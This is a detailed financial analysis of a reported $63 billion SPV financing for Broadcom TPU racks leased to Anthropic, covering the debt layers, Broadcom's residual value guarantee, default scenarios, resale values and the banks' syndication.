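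In their press release, Broadcom and the lenders announced only the total, the names of the lead lenders and the year of the first deliveries. Everything known about the size of the layers comes from unnamed people who talked to reporters. The interest rates and the owner of the SPV are still not public.

### How the money moves

The financing starts with Anthropic's promise to pay rent. Epoch AI explains that in June the SPV borrowed against Anthropic's commitment to a five-year lease. The October lenders presumably rely on a signed lease too.

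Little of the $63 billion has probably been paid out yet. The lenders have promised cash and will presumably provide it as racks become ready, starting in 2027. Until then, Broadcom bears the cost of building the racks. If the financing collapsed before delivery, Broadcom would be left with racks that Anthropic could not easily buy with its own money.

When a batch is ready, the SPV draws on the loans and soon passes the cash to Broadcom as payment. Apart from its guarantee, Broadcom has then made an ordinary sale. The SPV owns the racks, and the lenders have liens on them. Broadcom reported its side of the deal to the US securities regulator on 27 October. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) notes that Broadcom used the heading for new debts and for obligations under off-balance-sheet arrangements, which can cost a company money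 although they do not appear among its debts.

Anthropic then installs the racks and starts to pay rent. The $63 billion pays for chips and networking equipment, and the parties did not mention buildings or electricity. Anthropic will have to pay for those under other contracts, as it does for the June racks.

The SPV would normally use the rent to cover its own small running costs, then pay the senior lenders, then the junior lenders. The SPV's owner keeps anything left over. That may be very little while the loans are outstanding, but the SPV still owns the racks when the lease ends. If they lose a fifth of their value every year, as Bank of America's analyst assumed for the June racks, $63 billion of equipment would still be worth about $21 billion after five years. If the rent has repaid all the debt by then, the owner keeps that value. The parties have not said whether Anthropic may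 extend the lease or buy the racks when it ends, so it is unclear who would profit if the old chips turned out to be worth a lot.

| Party | Role | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The SPV | Borrows, owns the racks, collects the rent | Cannot repay its loans without the rent |
| Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley | Arrange the senior loans | Anthropic and Broadcom both fail to pay |
| Blackstone | Provides the committed junior debt | Anthropic stops paying and the racks sell for too little |
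| Other junior investors, not yet named | Provide the rest of the junior debt | The same as Blackstone's |
| Broadcom | Sells the racks and guarantees the senior loans | Has to cover a shortfall after a default |
| Anthropic | Uses the racks and pays the rent | Owes the rent even if it has no use for the racks |

Anthropic is nearly absent from the press release, which quotes executives of Blackstone, the three banks and Broadcom and names those companies' law firms, but does neither for Anthropic. This fits Anthropic's position as a tenant that borrows nothing from these lenders. The release leaves open which Anthropic company will sign the lease. Under the equipment lease that Rijo found among the S-1 exhibits, a subsidiary owes the rent. If a subsidiary is the tenant here too, the lenders would surely want the parent company to guarantee the rent, because a subsidiary may have few assets.

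Morgan Stanley was Broadcom's lead adviser in June. In October it became one of the lenders, and the investment bank Evercore advised Broadcom instead. The cover of Anthropic's S-1 also lists Morgan Stanley among the banks selling Anthropic's shares. The bank thus earns fees from Anthropic's IPO while lending against Anthropic's rent, which gives it a second reason to want the IPO to succeed.

### How the $63 billion divides

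Reuters' sources put the senior loans at about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to KSL. The Wall Street Journal gave a slightly different split, as reported in 董's Chinese-language article *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资* on the financial news site Wallstreetcn.

| Layer | Press release | Reuters' sources | Wall Street Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior loans | No amount | About $43.5 billion | About $42 billion |
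| Junior debt | No amount | No amount | About $18 billion |
| Blackstone's share of the junior debt | No amount | No amount | $9 billion |
| Equity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Total | $63 billion | $63 billion | $63 billion |

The Journal's two layers add up to $60 billion, $3 billion short of the total, possibly because the figures are older. 董 links to a Wallstreetcn headline of 6 October, nearly three weeks before the announcement, that already gave $42 billion of senior and $18 billion of junior debt. The deal may have grown slightly after that. The June deal also changed size before it closed, though it shrank slightly. If Reuters' figure for senior debt is right and the rest is junior debt, the junior layer is $19.5 billion.

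Some of the gap could also be equity, since an SPV needs an owner and the owner usually puts in some money. The senior loans reported by Reuters and the junior debt reported by the Journal add up to $61.5 billion, which leaves $1.5 billion, or 2.4% of the total. In June the equity was 2.3%. The similar share hints at equity, but rounding alone could produce it, and no party has disclosed any equity.

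On either set of figures, the senior lenders are better protected than in June, because about 31% of the money ranks below them, up from 15%. If the SPV spent all $63 billion on racks and Anthropic defaulted before repaying anything, selling the racks for 69% of their price would cover the senior loans. In June it would have taken 85%. Broadcom benefits too, since it pays only after the sale has failed to cover the senior loans.

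This protection raises the average interest rate. At June's rates, the SPV would pay an average of about 6.6% on the October debt, compared with about 6% on the June debt, because more of the October debt is junior. The junior lenders also rely on Anthropic to a degree that hardly any lender did in June. Blackstone's $9 billion alone is twice the junior layer of the June deal.

Not all of the junior debt has a committed lender yet. A commitment is a binding promise to lend a set amount on agreed terms if the borrower meets certain conditions. The parties called Blackstone the "sole provider of the committed portion" of the junior debt, so another portion must be uncommitted. If the Journal is right that Blackstone supplies half, at least $9 billion must come from elsewhere, and the parties have not named another lender.

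The firm commitments therefore total $51 billion to $52.5 billion, with $42 billion to $43.5 billion from the banks and $9 billion from Blackstone. The remaining $10.5 billion to $12 billion, or 17% to 19% of the $63 billion, had no publicly named source when the deal was announced. Reuters' statement that the four firms will provide $63 billion is probably too simple.

According to the Wallstreetcn headline of 6 October, the junior debt was to wait for Anthropic's IPO. This makes sense because junior lenders have no guarantee from Broadcom, so they care far more than the banks about how much cash Anthropic has. Anthropic hopes to raise roughly $59 billion, about three times the junior layer. It says the banks selling the shares may also buy up to 123.75 million more from the company, which would add about $9 billion. Anthropic will spend much of this on other things, but with tens of billions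 of dollars in the bank, it is unlikely to miss its first rent payments.

If Anthropic completes the IPO before the first racks arrive in 2027, the SPV can look for the remaining junior lenders before it needs most of their money. If the IPO slips or disappoints, the SPV might have to offer a higher rate, buy fewer racks or ask Broadcom for help. It could not do without the money, because with only Blackstone's $9 billion ranking below $43.5 billion of senior loans, the cushion would shrink to about 17%, close to its June level, and the SPV would have much less to spend.

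### Interest rates, dates and missing terms

Neither the senior nor the junior interest rate is public. 董, citing the Journal, writes that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, agreed to a higher rate on the bank loans in the final talks, and the banks in turn promised to cap it. June's rates of 5.75% for most of the senior debt and 8.5% for the junior debt are the obvious starting point for an estimate, but the actual rates may well be higher.

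Suppose the SPV borrows $43.5 billion at 5.75% and $19.5 billion at 8.5%, all at once. It would owe about $4.2 billion of interest in the first year. Repaying the debt in five equal yearly payments at the average rate of 6.6% would take about $15.2 billion a year, or $76 billion in total. Each extra percentage point of interest on the whole debt would add roughly $0.4 billion to the yearly payment.

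It is not clear who bears that extra cost, because the parties have not disclosed whether Anthropic's rent moves with interest rates. The SPV owes the interest but pays it from that rent. Reuters had reported the size of Anthropic's lease commitment by 1 October, before Tan agreed to the higher rate. If the rent was already fixed, the extra interest must come out of the owner's profit or the price Broadcom gets for its racks. If the rent moves with interest rates, Anthropic pays the extra interest.

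The banks plan to turn about half of the senior loans into bonds, which is the best clue to the debt's maturity, the date by which the borrower must repay. According to Bloomberg, cited by 董, the bonds would probably run for about five years, with the principal repaid in instalments. To repay them, the borrower would need steady rent for about as long. Anthropic's June leases ran for five years, and so does the $125.2 billion commitment in its prospectus. The October lease is probably the same length, although the press release does not give it. It is not known how long the junior debt runs, or whether the SPV repays it gradually or all at the end.

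The parties have also not published a schedule for drawing the loans. Under the June plan, the SPV was to draw its debt in about 16 stages over a little more than a year. If a similar schedule began in early 2027, the last racks would arrive in the first half of 2028. The rent would also start in stages, so Anthropic's payments would build up gradually. The SPV would then never owe the full $63 billion at once, as long as it started repaying the early draws before it made the last ones.

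There is also no public figure for the number of racks or the computing capacity. The June deal financed somewhat more than 1 GW for about $35 billion. At that price, $63 billion would buy about 1.8 GW or a little more, roughly half of the 3.5 GW that Anthropic agreed in April to take. This estimate is rough because newer chips may cost more or less per gigawatt.

### The $125.2 billion lease

The lease in the October deal is very probably part of the $125.2 billion that Anthropic has committed to pay for TPU capacity. The parties say the deal is part of an agreement that Broadcom had already announced, almost certainly the 3.5 GW agreement in Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 6 April. The $125.2 billion commitment in the prospectus is also for a lease of TPU capacity tied to Broadcom.

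However, the press release does not mention the $125.2 billion, and 董 gives the two amounts together without explaining how they relate. The link between them is an inference from the dates and the equipment.

On the assumptions above, the SPV needs about $76 billion of rent over five years, or about 60% of the $125.2 billion. Its rent could therefore fit within that total, leaving about $49 billion of rent for something else.

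The rest may be for racks that still need financing. If $76 billion of rent supports $63 billion of borrowing, $125.2 billion would support about $104 billion. At June's price per gigawatt, that would buy about 3 GW or a little more, close to the 3.5 GW in the April agreement. Broadcom would then have to arrange at least one more large financing for the same capacity, or keep some of the racks itself.

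The $125.2 billion may also include the June racks. At June's rates, the SPV in that deal needs about $41 billion over five years to repay its notes. Together the two SPVs would need about $117 billion, and their running costs and the owners' profits could account for much of the remaining $8 billion. In that case, lenders have already agreed to finance nearly everything Anthropic has committed to lease. Reuters described a single five-year lease, which counts slightly against this explanation, but companies often combine several contracts into one figure in a prospectus.

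A third possibility, that Anthropic owes the October rent on top of the $125.2 billion, is much less likely. Anthropic's S-1, which is meant to tell investors what the company owes, became public on the day of the deal and would probably have included a further commitment of about $76 billion.

Adding the $63 billion to the $125.2 billion would therefore count the same racks twice, since the rent repays the loans.

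### Whether Anthropic can pay the SPV in notes

Anthropic may pay up to $42 billion of rent by giving Broadcom convertible notes instead of cash. The SPV cannot use such notes, because it has to pay its lenders in dollars every month or quarter and they have not agreed to accept notes instead. If Anthropic paid part of the SPV's rent in notes, someone else would have to put in the cash.

The wording of the note agreement suggests that this cannot ordinarily happen. Rijo reports that the notes can replace only rent owed to Broadcom itself. In June, Broadcom transferred its leases to the investor's company, so Anthropic then owed its rent to that company. If Broadcom does the same in October, Anthropic will owe the rent to the SPV rather than Broadcom and would have to pay it in cash.

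Broadcom probably does not rent the racks from the SPV and lease them on to Anthropic, taking Anthropic's notes and paying the SPV from its own money. If Broadcom owed the rent itself, the lenders could demand it from Broadcom and would have little need for a separate guarantee of the racks' value. The parties also described the SPV as leasing the racks directly to Anthropic.

There might still be a side agreement. The note agreement allows Broadcom to bring in a financing partner, who could pay the SPV cash in exchange for Anthropic's notes. This would be consistent with the purpose of the ban on paying out the notes in cash, because no cash would reach Anthropic. The public descriptions do not make clear whether the contract permits it.

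The SPV needs about $3.8 billion a quarter, on the estimate above. If Anthropic paid a third of that in notes, Broadcom or its partner would have to supply nearly $1.3 billion every quarter, or about $25 billion over five years. Broadcom's business brings in enough cash to afford this, but if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom might have to pay the senior lenders under its guarantee while also holding billions of dollars of notes that Anthropic could not repay.

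If the notes cannot pay the SPV, they are useful only for racks that Broadcom leases to Anthropic directly. The $49 billion of rent left over from the October deal would let Anthropic use almost the whole $42 billion if Broadcom remained the landlord, but none of it if Broadcom passed every lease to an SPV. The two companies signed the agreement in March, before either SPV deal, when Broadcom may have expected to own far more of the racks for far longer. Anthropic still presented the notes to investors in the autumn as a way to pay for its chips, so the two companies presumably expect Anthropic to owe Broadcom some rent directly.

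Cash rent is better for the lenders because it shows at once whether Anthropic can afford the racks. If Anthropic paid in notes instead, it could look healthy for many quarters while its debt to Broadcom grew.

### What the parties said, and how the market reacted

Tan said the deal shows that capital is available to finance the growth of AI computing. That matters most to Broadcom, whose sales forecasts depend on customers who need such financing. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said demand for AI is an enormous opportunity to finance computing capacity.

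The banks gave similar reasons but emphasized different things. Jim DeMare of Bank of America spoke of turning technology plans into physical infrastructure, and Dan Simkowitz of Morgan Stanley spoke of developing new ways to finance it. Vis Raghavan of Citi mentioned his bank's expertise in distribution, which means selling debt on to other investors. Anthropic gave a reason only for the April agreement, saying that the new capacity would power its Claude models and help it meet customer demand (Anthropic, 2026).

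Broadcom's shares rose 4.2% on Tuesday 27 October, the day after the announcement, according to a Fortune report cited in AiSeek's *Broadcom Arranges $63 Billion Financing for Anthropic Chip Access* (2026). The deal may explain only part of the rise, because AI stocks also led the wider market up and investors had just seen Anthropic's S-1 for the first time. Shareholders have more to gain from the deal than Broadcom's bondholders, because they share in the profit on tens of billions of dollars of racks. Bondholders get the same interest as before, even though Broadcom has taken on another large guarantee.

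## Broadcom's guarantee and who loses if Anthropic stops paying

In the October press release, Broadcom and the lenders gave only the size of Broadcom's residual value support, "the amount equivalent to the first lien portion of the financing". The method of calculating a payment comes from the report that Broadcom filed with the US securities regulator the next day, 27 October. According to Bloomberg's account of the filing, cited by 董, if Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom would owe the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount and what the racks fetch. As a formula:

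payment = max(0, 0.725 × L − R)

L is the outstanding lease amount, meaning what Anthropic still owes when it defaults. R is the sum the SPV gets for the racks. If R is more than 72.5% of L, Broadcom pays nothing.

### What the guarantee covers

"Outstanding lease amount" could mean all the rent still to come, or only the part that pays off the price of the racks, excluding future interest. The numbers fit the narrower meaning. By the previous section's estimate, the SPV needs about $76 billion of rent over five years, and 72.5% of that is $55 billion, far more than the senior loans. But 72.5% of $60 billion is $43.5 billion, exactly the figure Reuters' sources gave for the senior loans. L therefore probably peaks at about $60 billion and shrinks as Anthropic pays, like the balance on a mortgage.

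It is less clear why L would peak at $60 billion when the financing is $63 billion. Fees and interest during the delivery period could account for the difference, or Anthropic may have paid off $3 billion of the early racks by the time the last ones arrive.

Under the reported formula, Broadcom pays only if Anthropic defaults. A fall in the hardware's value costs Broadcom nothing as long as Anthropic keeps paying. *브로드컴 ② 430억달러 보증 부담에도 월가 "위험 제한적, 상승 여력 크다* (김, 2026) describes the promise more broadly, saying that Broadcom bears the loss if the hardware loses value faster than expected or if the lease falls through. An ordinary residual value guarantee pays out at the end of a lease if the equipment is worth less than agreed. In this deal, L has fallen to zero by the end of the lease, so Broadcom would owe nothing even if the racks were worthless. Despite its name, the promise is closer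 to a partial guarantee of Anthropic's rent.

Some of the terms that would matter most in a dispute are not public, including which breaches count as a default and how long Anthropic has to make up a missed payment. In the June deal, Broadcom can take over the lease instead of paying the shortfall, but it is not known whether it has that option here.

The formula also caps what Broadcom could owe. If the racks sold for nothing, Broadcom would owe the maximum, 72.5% of L, or $43.5 billion at the peak. 董 mentions no separate dollar limit like the $29 billion one in June.

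董 reports that Broadcom thinks it is unlikely to have to pay. Broadcom knows Anthropic's orders and plans better than most outsiders do, so its opinion has some value. But it formed that opinion while trying to sell about $60 billion of racks, and it probably would not have signed the guarantee if it had thought payment likely.

### Three possible defaults

The cases below are illustrations, not forecasts. They leave out sale costs, unpaid interest and delays, and assume that the SPV always owes its senior lenders 72.5% of L.

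| | L | R | 72.5% of L | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders collect | Left for junior lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early default, poor sale | $60 billion | $25 billion | $43.5 billion | $18.5 billion | $43.5 billion | $0 |
| Early default, good sale | $60 billion | $50 billion | $43.5 billion | $0 | $43.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| Later default, very poor sale | $30 billion | $10 billion | $21.75 billion | $11.75 billion | $21.75 billion | $0 |

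If Anthropic defaults, the banks still get all their money back in each case. They would lose money only if Broadcom failed too. In the poor early sale, the racks bring in only 57% of what the senior lenders are owed, and Broadcom's payment covers the rest.

The junior lenders are unprotected. Even in the good sale, when the racks sell for more than 80% of L, they recover $6.5 billion of their $19.5 billion, or a third. If they shared that in proportion to what they lent, Blackstone would get back about $3 billion of its $9 billion. If the SPV's owner has put in any equity, it loses that first.

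The banks could still lose money if the loans shrink more slowly than the lease. Suppose L has fallen to $30 billion but the SPV still owes its senior lenders $25 billion. The racks and Broadcom together would then provide $21.75 billion, leaving the banks $3.25 billion short. Lenders normally match the two schedules to avoid this, and the parties' statement that the support equals the first-lien portion suggests that they did so here. A long dispute over the sale could also delay repayment, and the guarantee might not cover the interest that builds up in the meantime.

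The guarantee also changes who gains from a higher sale price for the racks. Each extra dollar saves Broadcom a dollar until the proceeds reach 72.5% of L, and after that it goes to the junior lenders. The banks get the same amount either way, so they would probably prefer a quick sale. Senior lenders usually control the sale of collateral, so Broadcom and Blackstone would want the right to delay the sale or bid for the racks themselves.

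A default might not lead to a sale. An American company in bankruptcy can generally keep a lease if it makes up the missed payments and keeps paying. Anthropic needs computing power to earn revenue, so it would have good reason to keep the racks it could use profitably and give up the rest. Fewer racks would then go on the market, but they would probably be the ones other companies wanted least.

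Even after a sale, Anthropic would still owe the SPV for breaking the lease. The junior lenders might recover something from that claim, but they would be competing with Anthropic's other creditors. Broadcom would probably be one of those creditors, because a guarantor that has paid can usually seek repayment from the company that defaulted.

### What used TPU racks might be worth

The contract determines every term in the formula except R. R depends on a market that barely exists, and the best available evidence of its value is indirect.

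Companies that own AI servers spread the cost over the years they expect to use them, and their estimates of that period differ. From January 2025, Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half. Alphabet, Google's parent, uses six years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that two to three years was more realistic for AI chips, and that the large technology companies were overstating their profits.

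Old chips have so far stayed in use. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said that same month that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full capacity. The cloud company CoreWeave reported that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, at a price within 5% of the original. Both companies benefit if investors believe chips last a long time, but a signed renewal is better evidence of that than an accounting estimate.

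This evidence comes from a period of shortage, though, and concerns chips that stayed where they were. An SPV selling tens of billions of dollars of racks at once, after its only tenant had failed, would be in a much weaker position. A chip can also remain useful to its owner long after its resale price has collapsed.

How fast prices fall matters a lot to Broadcom. The table below varies the 20% yearly fall that Bank of America's analyst assumed for the June deal, but keeps his extra 25% drop on default. It assumes that $60 billion of racks arrive all at once and that L shrinks like the balance of a five-year loan at 6.6%, the average rate estimated earlier.

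| Yearly fall in rack prices | Broadcom pays after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | $4.4 billion | $5.7 billion | $3.6 billion |
| 40% | $8.9 billion | $11.5 billion | $9.4 billion |
| 50% | $13.4 billion | $16.5 billion | $13.5 billion |

At the analyst's own 20%, Broadcom would pay nothing in October's structure, whereas he estimated that it would lose about $2.9 billion in the June deal. The difference comes from October's thicker junior layer. After one year the racks would sell for $36 billion, just above the $35.9 billion that Broadcom guarantees, and the junior lenders would lose nearly everything. Blackstone must be relying on Anthropic's rent far more than on the racks' resale value.

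If the racks lose value faster, Broadcom would lose the most from a default about two years into the lease, when the racks have lost much of their value and Anthropic has not yet paid off enough of the lease. The later default in the first table, with racks worth $10 billion when L is $30 billion, would come a little under three years into the lease. For $60 billion of racks to fall that far by then, they would have to lose nearly half their value every year, or somewhat less if the default itself lowered the price.

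Broadcom helps develop the TPUs that replace those in the racks it has guaranteed. Each new generation earns Broadcom money but also lowers the price of those racks. The price falls most where electricity is scarce, because a data center with a fixed supply of power earns more by using it for the most efficient machines.

The racks' resale value also depends on how many companies could use them. Much AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so a company that has never used TPUs would want a discount to make up for the time and skilled engineers needed to adapt its programs. AI companies that already rent TPUs from Google could switch more easily, but few of them could use this many racks.

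Google is the most obvious buyer. It has the software, engineers and data centers to run the racks, and it could rent them to its cloud customers. But it also has a good supply of new machines. Broadcom has agreed to supply it with future TPUs and, until as late as 2031, with networking and other components for its AI racks. Google would have little need for old racks unless new ones were scarce or the old ones were very cheap. It has not publicly promised to buy them, or to keep their software up to date for another buyer.

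A buyer also needs somewhere to put the racks, which require a lot of power and usually liquid cooling, which many older data centers lack. If the buyer can take over the site as well, it gets a working data center, which may be worth more than the racks alone when power is hard to get. If the building's owner wants it back, the SPV must pay to move heavy, delicate equipment, and the racks earn nothing in the meantime.

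All these influences on R depend on why Anthropic stopped paying. If it lost its customers to OpenAI or Google, those companies would need more computing power, and the racks might sell well. If customers cut their spending on AI altogether, everyone would have spare chips. Anthropic would then be most likely to default when its racks were worth least, which is called wrong-way risk. In that case, an average resale price is a poor guide to Broadcom's loss, because Broadcom pays only after a default, and defaults would be concentrated in years when resale prices were low.

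Nvidia has tried to leave more of this judgment to investors. In August it announced a plan with six firms, including Apollo and Blackstone, to raise more than $500 billion over the long term for AI computing equipment. In *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*, 황 (2026) writes that the financiers in Nvidia's plan are meant to assess the equipment's value independently, while Broadcom takes on part of that risk. The banks in the October deal therefore have less need to estimate what a used TPU rack is worth, and their willingness to lend is weak evidence about R.

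### The exposure set against Broadcom's finances

The October guarantee is in addition to the one from June. The table compares the two with figures from Broadcom's quarterly report for the period to 3 May 2026.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| June guarantee, maximum | $29 billion |
| October guarantee, maximum on the estimate above | $43.5 billion |
| Both guarantees | $72.5 billion |
| Broadcom's debt | $64.9 billion |
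| Shareholders' equity | $87.7 billion |
| Cash | $19.6 billion |
| Cash generated by the business in six months | $18.8 billion |

The two maximums total $72.5 billion (unrelated to the 72.5% in the formula), which is more than all of Broadcom's debt and equal to 83% of its equity. The equity would be hard to draw on in a crisis because it is smaller than the $97.8 billion of goodwill on Broadcom's balance sheet. Goodwill is the amount Broadcom paid for past acquisitions above the value of their identifiable assets, and it can't be sold to pay a lender.

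The two guarantees will probably not peak at the same time, because Broadcom's exposure under the June guarantee should be highest in September 2027, while the last racks in the October deal may not arrive until 2028. If the June exposure has fallen to about $22 billion by the middle of 2028, the combined exposure would peak at around $65 billion.

Broadcom would owe that much only if every rack were worthless. If the racks covered half of the guaranteed amount, it would owe about $33 billion, a little less than its business would generate in a year at the rate of the first half of fiscal 2026. The $18.5 billion it would owe in the poor early sale is about what the business generated in those six months. Over the same period, Broadcom paid $6.2 billion in dividends and spent $8.5 billion buying back shares. To pay the guarantee, it could suspend the repurchases, borrow, or do both.

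Broadcom's capacity to pay is growing. For the following quarter, Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion, 86% more than a year earlier, and operating income of $16 billion, up from $10.8 billion the quarter before. But much of this growth comes from AI chips. In a general slump, Broadcom would face claims under both guarantees while its sales fell, and it might be left with parts ordered for racks it could no longer sell. Both deals depend on the same tenant, so having two of them does little to spread the risk.

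Broadcom is also exposed to as much as $42 billion through the Broadcom notes. The three limits total $114.5 billion, but Broadcom is very unlikely to reach them all at once. Both guarantees shrink as Anthropic pays its rent, and the notes could take years to build up.

Broadcom's profit on the racks would offset some of these losses. In the poor early sale, it would pay $18.5 billion, or 31% of $60 billion, so it would still come out ahead if it had earned more than 31 cents on each dollar of racks. Across all its products, Broadcom kept about 72 cents of each dollar of sales after direct costs in the quarter to May. The margin on racks must be a good deal lower, because complete racks contain many parts that Broadcom buys from others, while some of its other products are software licences, which cost almost nothing to supply. The payment might therefore wipe out most of Broadcom's profit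 on the racks, or slightly exceed it.

Tan has defended the guarantees on similar grounds. On the September results call, he said Broadcom was considering residual value guarantees for two leading AI labs, and that it "makes economic sense" to invest in them, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Broadcom's finance chief, Amie Thuener, said the aim was to bridge the gap between the labs' current cash flow and the large upfront investments they have to make.

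### How Broadcom accounts for the promise

Tan called the guarantees contingent liabilities, obligations that become payable only if an uncertain event occurs. Broadcom does not have to list $43.5 billion among its debts. Under US accounting rules, a company that gives a guarantee normally records its fair value at the start, even if it expects never to pay. That value is roughly what the company would charge an unrelated party for the same promise. The company discloses the maximum it could have to pay in the notes to its accounts, as Broadcom did in June with the $29 billion limit.

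The June interest rates put the guarantee's value at no more than 2.75 percentage points a year. At that rate, the October guarantee, which covers $43.5 billion at first and shrinks over five years, would be worth about $3.7 billion. The true figure should be lower, because the thicker junior layer makes Broadcom less likely to have to pay. Broadcom's balance sheet may therefore show less than a tenth of what it could owe.

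Broadcom can normally count most of the price of the racks as revenue when it hands them over. It would probably count the part that pays for the guarantee gradually over the lease. If a default looked likely, Broadcom would have to record the loss it expected without waiting for the SPV to sell the racks. That would reduce its profits suddenly, perhaps years after it had reported the profit on the sale.

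This treatment assumes that the SPV is a separate company for accounting purposes. Under US rules, a company must include an SPV in its own accounts if it both directs the SPV's most important activities and bears a significant share of its gains or losses. Broadcom is exposed to losses. If it also controlled what happened to the racks after a default, its auditors would have to consider whether it directed the SPV. If they concluded that it did, all of the SPV's debt would appear on Broadcom's balance sheet, and the sale of the racks would no longer count as a sale to an outsider. Broadcom has not indicated that it expects this.

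### Moody's warning and the $370 billion ceiling

The rating agency Moody's called Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, according to KSL. It also warned that the risk would grow if Broadcom made several such deals in a short period to meet AI labs' large funding needs.

Broadcom has already done two of these deals in less than five months, and it may soon do a third. 董 links to a Wallstreetcn headline of 8 October about a Broadcom plan to raise $30 billion of debt for OpenAI. If Broadcom guaranteed 69% of that, as in the October deal, its maximum exposure would rise by almost $21 billion. Having OpenAI as a second tenant would help if only Anthropic got into trouble, but not much in a slump that hurt both companies.

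Stock analysts were less worried than rating agencies. 김 reports that Wall Street considers the risk limited and the likely gain for the shares large. The brokerage D.A. Davidson raised its recommendation on Broadcom's shares from neutral to buy after the deal, according to CNBC reporting cited by AiSeek. A shareholder can accept a small chance of a large loss in return for years of higher sales, but a rating agency assesses whether Broadcom will repay its debts, and higher sales help with that only up to a point.

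Bank of America's August report estimated that Broadcom's exposure would be at most about $370 billion if the platform reached the full 20 GW that Apollo and its partners plan. This is well below the $700 billion that the chips might cost, presumably because Broadcom does not guarantee the junior debt and because the tenants will have paid off part of the early leases before the last ones begin. The Information, which published the $700 billion figure, also called Broadcom's backstop very limited, Newsquawk reported.

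The loss in Bank of America's model was much smaller, at about $42 billion. (This is unrelated to the $42 billion of Broadcom notes or the similar figure for the senior loans.) The loss is about 11% of the ceiling, the same share as in the analyst's estimate for the June deal. He seems to have assumed similar resale prices for the whole platform, with the racks covering the other $328 billion.

If the racks sold for a quarter less than that, they would bring in $246 billion and the loss would roughly triple to $124 billion. A drop of that size would be quite possible if 20 GW of used racks came onto the market in a slump, because buyers have never had to absorb anything close to that amount. The model is more convincing for one failed tenant in a healthy market.

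The $370 billion is also a projection from a plan, and lenders have so far agreed to finance two deals worth a total of $98 billion. Broadcom guaranteed about 85% of the financing in the June deal and about 69% in the October deal. If later deals follow October's pattern rather than June's, the most Broadcom could owe for the same number of racks would be lower. That would require enough investors willing to hold the junior debt without Broadcom's protection.

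## Why some banks hesitated and how they plan to resell the loans

Bloomberg reported on 20 August 2026 that Broadcom was in talks to raise more than $60 billion, and perhaps as much as $100 billion, of debt for AI chips. *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) gives the proposed split as $60 billion to $70 billion of senior debt, part of which Broadcom would guarantee, and roughly $30 billion of junior debt. The deal announced in October was about a third smaller than this proposal.

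| Date of report | Senior debt | Junior debt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August | $60 billion to $70 billion | About $30 billion | Up to $100 billion |
| 2 October | $42 billion | $18 billion | $60 billion |
| 26 October | About $43.5 billion | No amount | $63 billion |

The 2 October figures also come from Bloomberg, as reported in The American Bazaar's *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (2026). Weak demand from lenders may explain the cut, but Broadcom may also have split the plan in two. The August talks were about chips for Anthropic "and other companies", and Deutscher (2026) suggested in *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* that OpenAI might be one of them. In October, Broadcom was reportedly planning a separate $30 billion financing for OpenAI. Together with the $63 billion for Anthropic, that makes $93 billion, within the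 range Bloomberg gave in August.

Apollo and Blackstone both took part in the August talks. By early October, Blackstone was leading the junior debt and would keep $9 billion of it and sell the rest. The American Bazaar mentioned Apollo only as a partner in the June deal. It is not publicly known why Apollo dropped out or whether it came close to committing money. In June, Apollo could place senior notes with its own insurer, Athene, while the October deal depends more on finding outside buyers later.

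### Passing the loans to other banks

On 5 October, three weeks before the announcement, the three lead banks began offering parts of the senior loans to other banks, a process called syndication, according to 李 in *创纪录AI芯片融资启动分销*. If the three had split the $43.5 billion equally and kept it all, each would have lent $14.5 billion against one company's rent payments.

The banks began with the easier part, the loans that Broadcom guarantees. 李 reports that the junior debt might follow only after Anthropic's IPO, when investors could read the company's accounts.

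The banks also gave prospective lenders a list of terms that included the Broadcom notes, the convertible debt Anthropic may use to pay some of its rent. This is weak evidence that the notes affect the rent the SPV will collect. The banks may have included them only to show that Anthropic could save cash on other racks, leaving more for the SPV's racks.

### The final weekend

According to 董, the Wall Street Journal reported on 27 October that some of the participating banks had considered leaving in the preceding weeks. Interest rates had risen and AI debt had come to look riskier, so these banks thought the loans no longer paid enough. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, negotiated with bank executives himself over the weekend of 24 and 25 October. The banks stayed after he agreed to a higher interest rate and a firmer promise to cover losses.

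It is unclear whether the doubtful banks were among the three leaders or among the banks they had invited to join. If an invited bank had dropped out, the others would have had to lend more, but losing a leader might have ended the deal. The timing probably strengthened the banks' position, because Anthropic's S-1 became public on the Monday and a failed chip financing would have been a bad start to the IPO.

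Bloomberg had already mentioned a guarantee in August, so the guarantee itself was not a concession from that weekend. Tan must have improved its terms, perhaps by raising the guarantee above the amount of the loans. Early reports put the senior loans at $42 billion, which is 70% of $60 billion. The final guarantee covers 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount, or $43.5 billion if that amount peaks at $60 billion. If the banks are still lending only $42 billion, they have $1.5 billion of extra cover for unpaid interest and the costs of a sale. But Reuters' sources put the loans themselves at $43.5 billion, in which case there is no extra cover.

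The Journal's account is consistent with Tan's public statement that capital is available for AI computing, but it also indicates that this capital was becoming more expensive.

### Why the banks had little room

According to the Journal, many banks were still holding loans they had promised to earlier AI projects and meant to resell. Some had sold loans at a discount to free up money for new ones. Others had kept them, which left those banks less room to lend for the October deal.

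An unsold loan limits a bank's other lending because regulators require the bank to fund part of every loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses do not fall on depositors. Assuming a bank needs $10 of capital for every $100 it lends, a $14.5 billion loan ties up $1.45 billion. A bank that resells the loan within three months can use the same capital for several deals a year.

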